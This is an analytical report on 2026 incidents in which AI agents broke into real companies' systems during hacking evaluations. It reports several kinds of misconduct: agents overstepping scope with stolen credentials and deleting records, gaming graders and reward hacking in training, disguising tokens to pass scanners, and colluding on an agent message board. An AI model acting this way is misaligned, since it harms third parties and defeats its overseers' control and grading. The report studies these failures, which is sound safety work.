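Another replay suggests that the setup played a larger part. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When the replays started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of them. The option to end the task would probably have prevented this breach, provided that the model used it early.

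The January breach seems to have begun in a similar way. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others because it discovered the breach later and the model is older. Its preliminary view is that the breach was no more severe than the other three. Giving the agent no way to leave the test was bad design, but it didn't force the agent to attack anyone.

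### Meta's short account

Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third-party service. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds, citing The Information, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal environment of the company it entered.

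Irregular told Meta about the breach, and Meta promised a full retrospective. In its August statement, Meta did not say when the breach happened, what the model had been told, whether it had identified the target as real or why it stopped. Irregular described the fault as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. That might mean that Meta's model had also been told it was offline, or it might refer only to the open internet connection. Misconfiguration therefore explains how Muse Spark got online, but it is unclear whether it also explains the rest of the model's conduct.

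### Google's three companies

Google said nothing publicly about its case, which arose from a test in May, until The Wall Street Journal reported on it. Google confirmed the report on 18 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one run, the model guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In other runs, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

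According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google says the model stopped each time after detecting that it had broken into a real service. Google therefore did not regard the incidents as misalignment, and it saw no need to disclose them because they had not harmed the companies. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from the systems. Google did not say which Gemini model was involved, only that it was not the latest.

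If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better than any of Anthropic's models. It stopped in all three of its intrusions, which is less likely to be luck than the single stop by Anthropic's research model. But it stopped only after it had got in, and it should have checked whose system it was entering before using the password. The shared name could excuse the first intrusion, since the model may have mistaken the company for its assigned target. The other two are harder to excuse, because the credentials belonged to companies that didn't share the target's name.

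The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google "kept it quiet for months". Google may have known for less time than that. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google first heard then, the breaches had gone unnoticed for about two months, and Google did not disclose them for another seven or eight weeks. Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs in that time, so Google had examples to follow.

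### Irregular's part in the error

The companies describe the same fault differently. Meta blames Irregular. In July Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, said that neither had known about the open connection, and promised to fix the problems as though it alone were responsible. Irregular acknowledges issues "on our end" and told Complex that it had fixed them. It also stresses that Meta's incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking, which defends its isolation technology more than its settings. The companies are not openly in dispute, since none denies that the connection should have been closed.

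A person familiar with the Meta case told Gold that some test environments deliberately have limited internet access, to imitate real threats. A contractor that offers tests both with and without internet access might therefore deliver one kind while its client writes instructions for the other, though this is a guess. Irregular said in August that it was still preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

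Anthropic's disclosures show mistakes by both Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular built the environments and picked the fictional company's name. Anthropic supplied the prompts, which contained a false statement about internet access and set no limits on scope. Either company could have tested the connection before the runs or read the logs during them.

Engadget lists OpenAI among the developers whose models got online through Irregular's error, but OpenAI has traced the Hugging Face breach to its own package server. The breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google seem to share one contractor and one kind of fault, so they are weaker evidence of carelessness across the industry than three unrelated breaches would be. This does not weaken the evidence about the models' conduct in the same way, because the three companies had trained their models separately.

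### The cases compared

| Model | Fault in the setup | What the model had been told | Signs that the target was real | Did it stop? | Disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open connection; fictional target had a real company's name | No internet access; no limits on scope | It recognised the company as real in all four runs | No | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open connection | The same | Protection against bots, genuine certificates, outside scanners | No; the session timed out | Anthropic, 30 July |
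| Anthropic's research model | Open connection; target shut down after 24 hours | The same | Mixed at first, then a real company's name | Yes, after breaking in | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open connection; no working way to abort | The same | Not yet studied in depth | It tried to abort, failed, then broke in | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Open connection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Meta, 5 August, after a press report |
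| Gemini | Open connection; fictional target had a real company's name | To get information from a fictional company | Google has not specified what the model noticed | Yes, after breaking in, according to Google | Google, 18 September, after a press report |

Mythos 5 is the only model known to have attacked a package index. Its malicious package put anyone who installed it at risk, including people with no connection to the exercise. Gemini found other people's credentials in code repositories and used them to enter company services. The other known targets were a company's database and infrastructure (Opus 4.7), a web application and cloud accounts (the research model), and a third-party service (Muse Spark). No developer has reported that a model changed source code in somebody else's repository in these cases, whereas OpenAI's agents did so in a draft at Hugging Face.

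### Where misconfiguration stops explaining

Several outside commentators read these events mainly as failures of containment. McKerchar had taken this view of OpenAI's breach and thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's disclosure, according to his article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. The analyst Kolsky, cited in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, argued that neither company's models would have hacked anybody without prompting, and that it was unclear whether models were escaping on their own. Another analyst there, Chirag Mehta, joked that Anthropic was boasting of having more victims than OpenAI.

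The suspicion that the disclosures were marketing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September assessment, which withdrew the most flattering parts of its July account, or with Google's preference for saying nothing. Kolsky's point about prompting is stronger. The models were told to break into something, and Anthropic's didn't need to escape because the way out was already open. But they were told to attack fictional companies, and a network fault can't explain why a model continues after it has good evidence that its target is real.

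Misconfiguration comes closest to fully explaining the cases where the model had reason to think it was attacking its assigned target. Those are Opus 4.7's first contact with the real company and perhaps Gemini's guessed password. Misconfiguration also explains much of what the research model did, because its target had vanished and it had no way to quit. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 deleted the records of a company it knew to be real, or why Gemini used credentials that belonged to other companies. Mythos 5's conduct is the hardest to attribute to the setup. The false statement about the internet helps explain why the model first thought it was in a simulation, but not why it kept believing this for some 1,800 actions as contrary evidence accumulated.

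Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if a clearer prompt had told it which systems were off limits. In September it tested part of this idea by adding a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. A rule at the start of a run lasting hundreds of actions might lose its effect in the same way, although it might also keep the model from heading out of scope in the first place, which the experiment did not test. Anthropic now asks its partners to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. It also asks them to monitor each run as it happens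 and end any that goes out of bounds.

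## Did the agents know they were outside their authority?

For most of its attack, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they had no permission to touch its systems, but continued anyway. How much these statements show about what the agents knew depends on what it means for a language model to know something and on how reliable its written reasoning is.

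### Knowledge and intent without consciousness

An agent can know about a limit without being conscious, in the sense that it holds information about the limit and uses it when choosing what to do. For example, an agent knows about a limit in this sense if it treats two servers differently because its user has authorised an attack on only one of them. But an agent might write "out of scope" merely because the phrase is common in security documents. One sentence in a transcript isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the agent's later actions matter too.

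An agent intends an outcome, rather than merely foreseeing it, when it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome. An agent that copies a private database to look for a scorer's source code intends to get the code. It may recognise that copying the database exposes customers' data, but it would be just as ready to take the code alone. An agent that wanted to expose the data would look for another way to do so if copying the database didn't.

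If an agent stops when somebody points out the limit, it can recognise the limit and gives it some weight. If it continues, it may have misunderstood the reminder, or understood it but given it little weight.

Nobody reminded the agents of their limits in July, and outside researchers couldn't repeat the attack with a reminder added because OpenAI had closed off access to the research model. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's later tests of its product instructions. The instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds. In these preliminary tests, Codex's harness and instructions could reduce break-ins during ExploitGym by more than 99 per cent, much as ChatGPT's did. This suggests that OpenAI's models can recognise such limits and follow them, although the harness may explain part of the drop.

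The agents did encounter some less explicit reminders that they were outside their authority. Hugging Face blocked connections that looked automated, and one agent then planned to try proxies that might pass for home internet connections. When stolen credentials stopped working on 13 July, one agent thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered making a new token for a software repository after its old one expired. A block or a credential that stops working is a fairly clear sign that access is unwelcome, but these agents treated it as a technical obstacle.

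### What a chain of thought can show

Models' reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint had changed the model's answer, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. One kind of hint presented the answer as something the model had gained unauthorised access to. Claude mentioned this kind in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent.

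These were short questions, which a model can often answer without writing much. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without writing it out. An attack that takes days is such a task, so the agents probably had to write down much of their plan. They didn't need to write down whether they had permission, because the attack would work just as well without that thought.

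Training can also make a chain of thought less candid. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a model penalised for writing about its cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of training, and its August review found that the models in the Hugging Face incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to trick the graders. Their reasoning is therefore probably more candid than it might have been with such training.

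If an agent wrote that it lacked permission, that is good evidence that it had that information when it chose its next action, but not mentioning permission is only weak evidence that it didn't know. The reasons an agent gave for acting are less reliable than its statements about what it was permitted to do, because it may have left out other reasons.

### What the agents wrote about permission

According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to exploit only one named flaw in its target and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. An agent could read this as a rule about scoring rather than a limit on where it was allowed to go. One agent considered tampering with a program that the scorer might run. It weighed the chance that this would help against the chance that it would ruin the task, and dropped the idea as too risky.

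Other agents wrote about permission. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This second agent gave reasons for overriding the limit it had stated, so it was probably doing more than repeating a stock phrase.

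The agents also had evidence from Hugging Face that some of the data was off limits. On the morning of 9 July, the founder of the message board found a dataset whose owner approved readers individually, and asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day agents requested access to several private datasets. Owners approved a few requests, but some agents got no reply. On 11 July many agents used the malicious uploads to download private datasets without approval. These may not have been the agents that had requested access, but the requests show that at least some agents understood they needed the owner's consent.

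It is unclear how many agents understood that they were exceeding their authority. Wijk and colleagues write in general terms that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from about 285 that OpenAI staff had selected. They found that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended, and found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

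They don't report how many of the transcripts showed this awareness. Suppose all of them did, and that they were a fair sample. If only 90 per cent of the agents had been aware, a sample of 30 would still show awareness every time in about 4 per cent of draws:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A sample of ten agents could give a perfect result even if the true share among the 700 that joined the attack were only 73 per cent. A perfect result would therefore support a claim about most of the agents, but not about all of them.

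Knowing that they were outside their authority rarely stopped the agents. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. At most about 50 of the 533 agents counted stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright. In their paraphrase of its reasoning, it noticed malicious datasets under a Hugging Face account, inferred that another agent had probably uploaded them, and decided to avoid this "malicious activity". This suggests that an agent could recognise the attack as wrong from what it saw, without a person reminding it.

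Agents that had doubts almost never thought of telling anyone outside the board. The researchers searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another recognised a "massive real HF security breach" but noted that there was no user to notify. Neither looked for a way to report what it had found. An agent that saw a private key in some logs did call for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the other agents.

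### How the account of the motive changed

In its first statement about its role, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face also thought the agents were after solutions. OpenAI's technical report in late August still said the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The METR and Redwood researchers, who published on the same day, thought the agents had been after information about the scorer more than solutions.

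The evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An AI analyst read the transcripts and tagged every reason it found for each agent's joining, so one agent could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
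| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of the agents were tagged with both motives, the scorer and the solutions. Of the 100 agents, 97 had one tag and 89 had the other, so at least 86 must have had both (97 + 89 − 100). The evidence that the scorer mattered more comes from a separate step, in which the analyst chose a main motive for each agent. The analyst chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 per cent.

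Wijk and colleagues warn that they did not have time to inspect the tags carefully, and that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, a record of another agent's run might contain a solution and also show how it was scored. The 100 agents joined in a single hour, when the board was already full of news about the attack, so they may not represent those that started it or joined later.

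The researchers' account is still more convincing than the earlier ones, because agents that could already calculate any flag needed a way past the scorer more than they needed solutions. This motive also shows that they knew the task's rules. If they had thought any correct flag would pass, they would have submitted one and had little reason to study the scorer.

But many agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. The founder's interest began with a dataset of runs by the model GLM-5 on CyberGym, a similar benchmark. By the time one of the attack's main coordinators explained its own interest, another agent had searched the GLM-5 material and found nothing. The coordinator hoped other hidden logs might contain something new, and reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

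The main organiser of the work on the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's systems helped to serve the programs the agents were supposed to attack, because agents could then replace those programs with easier versions they had built. It considered such a connection unlikely but assigned other agents to look for one. They found none, and the organiser seemed to lose interest.

### Finishing a task, or treating it as an exercise

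Before outsiders could read the transcripts, it was reasonable to doubt that the agents knew what they were doing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. She quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had made every destructive request to the company's cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

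The dry runs suggest that the agents did not want to destroy anything. They are weak evidence about whether the agents knew they were trespassing, because an intruder can also use a dry run to see what a stolen credential would allow. The agents' own statements about authorisation are more direct evidence, and they contradict the claim that no agent knew. An agent that wants to finish a task can still know that a particular way of finishing it is off limits.

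Some agents weren't trying to finish their own task. One, with a very large budget left, hesitated to run an experiment for the board because it would forfeit its own chance of passing. Others urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be "near zero". Devotion to its assigned task can't explain why it agreed to give up its run, even if the board's work was all about passing tasks.

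The agents might have believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, as some of Anthropic's models did. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the target programs. Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell why they thought this, or whether they had good reason to. But even if Hugging Face had hosted them, the agents were told only to use one flaw in one program.

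The agents' choice of words is also evidence against the explanation that they thought it was an exercise. They wrote of a "real researcher" and a real security breach, and distinguished Hugging Face's infrastructure from the server the user had authorised. Some may have believed it was an exercise without writing so, and the sample is too small to rule that out. But they showed much less sign of this belief than Mythos 5, which returned to it repeatedly in its transcript.

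### Following other agents

Agents on the board received requests and assignments that they may have taken for instructions. In the sample of 100, 25 had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The agents also developed their own rules, which let any of them post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action, and others often complied. One agent noticed that the board had no hold against using certain stolen cloud credentials outside Hugging Face, and seemed to take this as freedom to check what the credentials could do. Another, asked to risk its own run, reasoned that it "should obey collective".

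OpenAI lists three causes of the incident: impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages between models. The messages help explain why hundreds of agents joined within hours. They explain less well how the attack began, because the founder asked for Hugging Face credentials on its own initiative. The agent that found the tokens seems to have been acting on another agent's request, but nobody at OpenAI had given the board authority to make such requests.

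At least one agent saw this problem. In a paraphrased passage, it considered sharing a flaw it had found because keeping it secret might be unfair to the others. It then noted that the board was risky because the task hadn't told agents to help each other. Many people in organisations do things they know are forbidden because a colleague asks and everyone else is doing them. The agent that continued because its peers were attacking Hugging Face had already written that the attack was out of scope, so peer pressure seems to have affected its behaviour more than its understanding of the task's limits.

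The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the agents that wrote about the limit and then continued knew they were breaking a rule. Other agents may have followed the board without considering whether they had permission. The transcripts probably include both kinds, but the published checks can't establish the proportions.

### Knowing a limit and wishing harm

Agents that knew they were trespassing did not necessarily want to hurt anyone. Their published reasoning shows a lot of interest in the scorer and no sign that they aimed to damage Hugging Face. Some agents also avoided particular kinds of harm. One found a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's working machines and wrote that it should hold back because of "huge ethical risks". As far as Wijk and colleagues know, it didn't reboot or delete anything, but it kept using stolen credentials.

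Another agent found email credentials in the Modal customer's container and considered sending a polite request to the owner of a private dataset. It worried that this might be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent vetoed the email, and the one that had asked complied. In the notes, the objector has the handle of the agent that had found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and built the first malicious dataset, so the agent that objected to the email had apparently been willing to break into the company.

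This is an odd place to draw the line. Companies that invite hackers to test their systems often forbid social engineering, so the model may have learned that rule more firmly than the general one about needing permission. The episode shows that an ethical objection could change what these agents did, which weakens the excuse that they couldn't act on limits they recognised.

Most of the attempts at concealment that investigators found also had a narrow purpose. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and the reasons they gave always concerned the scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. For example, when a scanner rejected files containing a stolen token, one agent planned to disguise the token.

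Attempts to deceive people were much rarer. One agent described a malicious file as a test of "parser format validation". Another chose a stolen token from an established-looking account because a dataset's owner was more likely to approve a request from that account. These choices suggest that the agents expected an honest description or request to fail. The deceptions look like ways to get access, and there is no evidence that the agents wanted to hurt the people they misled. The AI analyst may have missed other cases, especially because it tended to side with the agents.

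The *Model Penal Code* makes a similar distinction for people, which is also useful for models. Someone acts purposely if they aim at a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. The agents quoted above knew that they were entering systems without permission, and they chose to enter them to learn about the scorer. It is less clear whether they considered what recovering from the intrusion would cost Hugging Face.

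## Did training teach the behaviour, and would that make it design?

Some of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face after writing that the attack was outside their task. They may have done so because training had rewarded their model for similar conduct. In early August, after OpenAI said the trouble had begun during a training run in May, Willison suspected that training was the key to what went wrong. OpenAI's review of its own training, published later in August, supports part of his suspicion.

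### How a reward can strengthen cheating

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This includes reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

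Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task that has no proper solution. In 63 of them it fails and receives a reward of 0. In the other it breaks into the machine that holds the answer, copies it and receives a reward of 1. The average reward is 1/64. A common type of training procedure compares each attempt with the average, and researchers call the difference the attempt's advantage:

Break-in: 1 − 1/64 ≈ +0.98

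Each failed attempt: 0 − 1/64 ≈ −0.016

The procedure strengthens whatever the model did in attempts with a positive advantage, so here it strengthens only the break-in. It slightly weakens what the model did in the other 63 attempts, including any in which it honestly reported that it could not do the task. This is an illustration, not OpenAI's actual algorithm, and real training combines results from many tasks.

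The same cheat would matter much less on a solvable task. If 32 attempts succeeded honestly and one by cheating, all 33 would have an advantage of about 0.48, and the cheat would get only 3 per cent of the total encouragement, compared with all of it on the unsolvable task. If no attempt cheats on the unsolvable task, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. In this simple scheme, a broken task therefore does no harm until the model finds a way to cheat on it.

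A penalty for cheating would change the incentive. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that in OpenAI's July test, an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating. Let *p* be the chance that a cheat goes unnoticed. Cheating then earns *p* on average and honesty earns 0, so cheating pays however small *p* is. If the grader instead deducted 1 for a detected cheat, the average would be

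*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

and cheating would pay only if it went unnoticed more than half the time.

Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. It could have affected the many agents that were already reasoning about their scores. But the July runs were a test, not training, so their scores could not have given the model a habit of cheating. That habit would have had to come from earlier training in which the graders had a similar gap.

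### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records of training and evaluation runs for misconduct and found that the models involved had cheated in training in ways the company had not known about. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in this setup, used it to reach the original program and copied that into its answer. It had briefly wondered whether this was allowed, and concluded: "We just need solve. Fine." The copied answer earned a high reward.

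Another agent had to publish a post, with an update time of noon on a particular date, on a social media site that OpenAI hosted inside the training environment. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with unrestricted privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this one.

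The agent that changed the time is easier to excuse than the one that copied the library, because it produced exactly the result OpenAI had asked for and had no proper way to do so. But the lesson it taught the model may have been just as bad, because in both cases the model was rewarded for taking more access when the tools it had been given were not enough, which is what agents did in July on a much larger scale.

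OpenAI also measured how often such behaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. As the run progressed, the model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch. It searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of its tools. The overall rate of unsanctioned communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

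OpenAI believes that this communication grew out of the model's training with an official collaboration tool. The model learned that working with other agents was useful, and in rare cases agents without the tool found their own channels. One would leave a note in a shared system, often just as a reminder to itself, and another would find the note and discover that it could reply. The research model was also in training in May and June, when agents were using the package server as a message board. Agents remember nothing of earlier runs, but training may have made the model more likely to look for such a channel. That could help explain why the agents built a new board within days of losing the old one.

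The charts are OpenAI's own and cover only part of the training. OpenAI drew the chart of serious communication on an enlarged scale, so the rate was probably still low at its peak. A rise during training also doesn't prove that rewards caused it, because the model was becoming more capable and could find openings it would have missed earlier. The copied library and the altered post are better evidence, since OpenAI could see both the misconduct and the reward that followed. OpenAI concludes only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, since training was outside their scope.

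The case that rewards taught the misconduct is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 than for OpenAI's agents. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of biased reasoning, the habit that led Mythos 5 to dismiss signs that it was on the real internet. It found no single cause. Some training transcripts contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning less common. These results do not rule out that training encouraged the recklessness Anthropic also saw.

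### Persistence and collaboration as aims

OpenAI rewarded cheating by mistake during training, but it set out to make the research model persistent and good at working with other agents. It wanted persistence because complex problems take a long time to solve, and collaboration because several agents can divide the work and finish sooner.

Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, objects to press coverage that emphasises what the agents decided and leaves out the people who trained them. He argues that developers "deliberately cultivated" the abilities behind the attack. His evidence includes a job listing in which OpenAI describes its agents as persistent, proactive and able to operate computers and collaborate with other agents. Anthropic likewise advertised Claude 4 for its work on long tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for dividing a job among several agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging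 Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, that he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because such collaboration is an industry trend.

Breunig is right that the attack depended on abilities that OpenAI wanted. But persistence is a better explanation of why an agent keeps going than of what it works on. A persistent agent could have spent its whole budget examining the program it was told to exploit. To explain why so many turned to other people's systems, we also need some other influence on their choices, such as the impossible tasks or rewards for similar conduct in training.

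OpenAI found that agents able to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Agents may become more willing to break rules as they run out of legitimate ideas, or these agents may simply have had more time to find the board. If an agent had a 2 per cent chance of finding it in each hour of work, 18 per cent of agents would have found it after 10 hours and 64 per cent after 50, even if they became no more willing to break rules. The participation figures fit both explanations, though OpenAI's description of agents turning to riskier methods over time supports the first.

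OpenAI understood the danger of persistence by mid-July. According to Breunig, the company published a post on the safety of long-running models a few days after the attack, before the full story was known. In it, OpenAI warned that a new model's persistence could lead it to exploit weaknesses in its environment. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of a sandbox, but this one "often kept trying". Staff must have seen this behaviour before the post was published, but its date doesn't establish whether they saw it before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

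### The protections OpenAI left off

OpenAI also chose to run ExploitGym without its production classifiers so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a weaker reason for leaving off the other protections, which included the standing instructions in its products and an automatic review in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

An agent told to leave outside systems alone could still show how well it could exploit the program it was given. A review could also have allowed attacks on that program and blocked all others, although OpenAI would have had to adapt it first. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its product settings would have prevented most break-ins at outside systems.

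OpenAI explains that research runs often lack the safeguards it uses for customers, but that practice doesn't justify omitting them from a hacking test. The company seems to have treated its safeguards as all or nothing, when it needed to remove only those that would have interfered with the measurement.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

Training can explain the breach only if a habit of small cheats, such as copying a library, carries over to serious ones, such as attacking strangers. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether it does.

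OpenAI did some of this work a year before the breach. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers followed a small reasoning model from the o3-mini family as it learned to cheat on the tests for programming tasks. Tool deception, in which a model misleads its user about its use of tools, increased as training went on and decreased in a comparison model. Because the two models were trained in similar ways, the difference is decent evidence that the cheating mattered, though misleading a user about a tool is very different from breaking into a company.

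Anthropic tested for more serious effects in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, its researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model went on to deceive and sabotage in other situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of the research, describes a test in which such models were asked to write a program for detecting reward hacking. They sabotaged the job, producing programs only 65 per cent as effective as normal ones. Ordinary safety training afterwards only partly fixed the problem. Strict instructions not to cheat made models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's headline. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban learns to ignore bans as well as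 to cheat.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks, written by a model, in which cheating would do varying amounts of harm. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating that did minor harm, and it then cheated much more often where the harm was serious. People who checked the tasks that allowed cheating judged that 88 per cent worked as intended. The experiment shows that the habit can spread to more harmful cases, but this model learned from ready-made examples, whereas OpenAI's discovered the cheats through rewards.

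The closest comparison with the Hugging Face breach comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew allowed cheating. They then placed the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations of recent incidents. In one based on the Hugging Face breach, it attacked its package server, stole credentials, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and attacked it anyway. The model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

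Hacker-Opus also resembles OpenAI's agents in its preoccupation with the grader. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misconduct. A model like this could pass many ordinary safety tests, and Qi and colleagues report that Hacker-Opus's faults were very hard to spot in them.

The comparison with the earlier version doesn't by itself separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more reinforcement learning, which might have made the model more persistent anyway. The researchers also chose environments because they were open to cheating, so Hacker-Opus probably had far more practice at cheating than a model from an ordinary training run. They consider it a plausible picture of what Anthropic's training might produce without its precautions, a description that is favourable to Anthropic.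 They conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it could not get high rates of reward hacking from any reinforcement learning run it was able to study. Many of the apparent cheats were honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed. The group instead trained four openly available models on examples of cheating. The low rates from reinforcement learning suggest that it does not always lead to much cheating, but they are weak evidence about what happens when companies train larger models for far longer.

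Together, the experiments make it likely that rewards for cheating contributed to the Hugging Face breach. They can't show how much, because nobody outside OpenAI can examine the research model or retrain it without the faulty tasks.

### The argument over design

Critics who blame OpenAI's choices make different accusations. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, accuses the company of carelessness. She blames the breach on its neglect of basic engineering and thinks that talk of the models' autonomy or intent is "a convenient framing" that lets the company avoid responsibility. Breunig comes closer to alleging design, since he holds that the agents combined abilities their developer had deliberately given them.

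The case for design is stronger if it rests on the rewards as well as the abilities. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* argues that a model may appear to pursue the goal in its instructions, but training has selected it for scoring well against graders. The developer chooses those graders. Suppose a bank pays its staff for every account they open and hardly checks whether the customers exist. If the staff invent customers, the bank cannot call this just an accident, even though no manager asked for it. On this view, behaviour that foreseeably results from incentives a company chose is at least partly the company's own work.

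The general danger was foreseeable. NIST, the US standards agency, lists cases in which evaluators had already caught models altering tests, finding existing answers or exploiting other loopholes. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found some looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. Those models were reading public pages, not breaking in, but their developers could see that Hugging Face was a natural place for a cheating agent to go. Breunig adds that Anthropic had introduced a test of impossible coding tasks with Claude Opus 4, to see whether a model would admit defeat or cheat, and had changed its training to discourage cheating. Developers therefore had an example of how to look for the problem.

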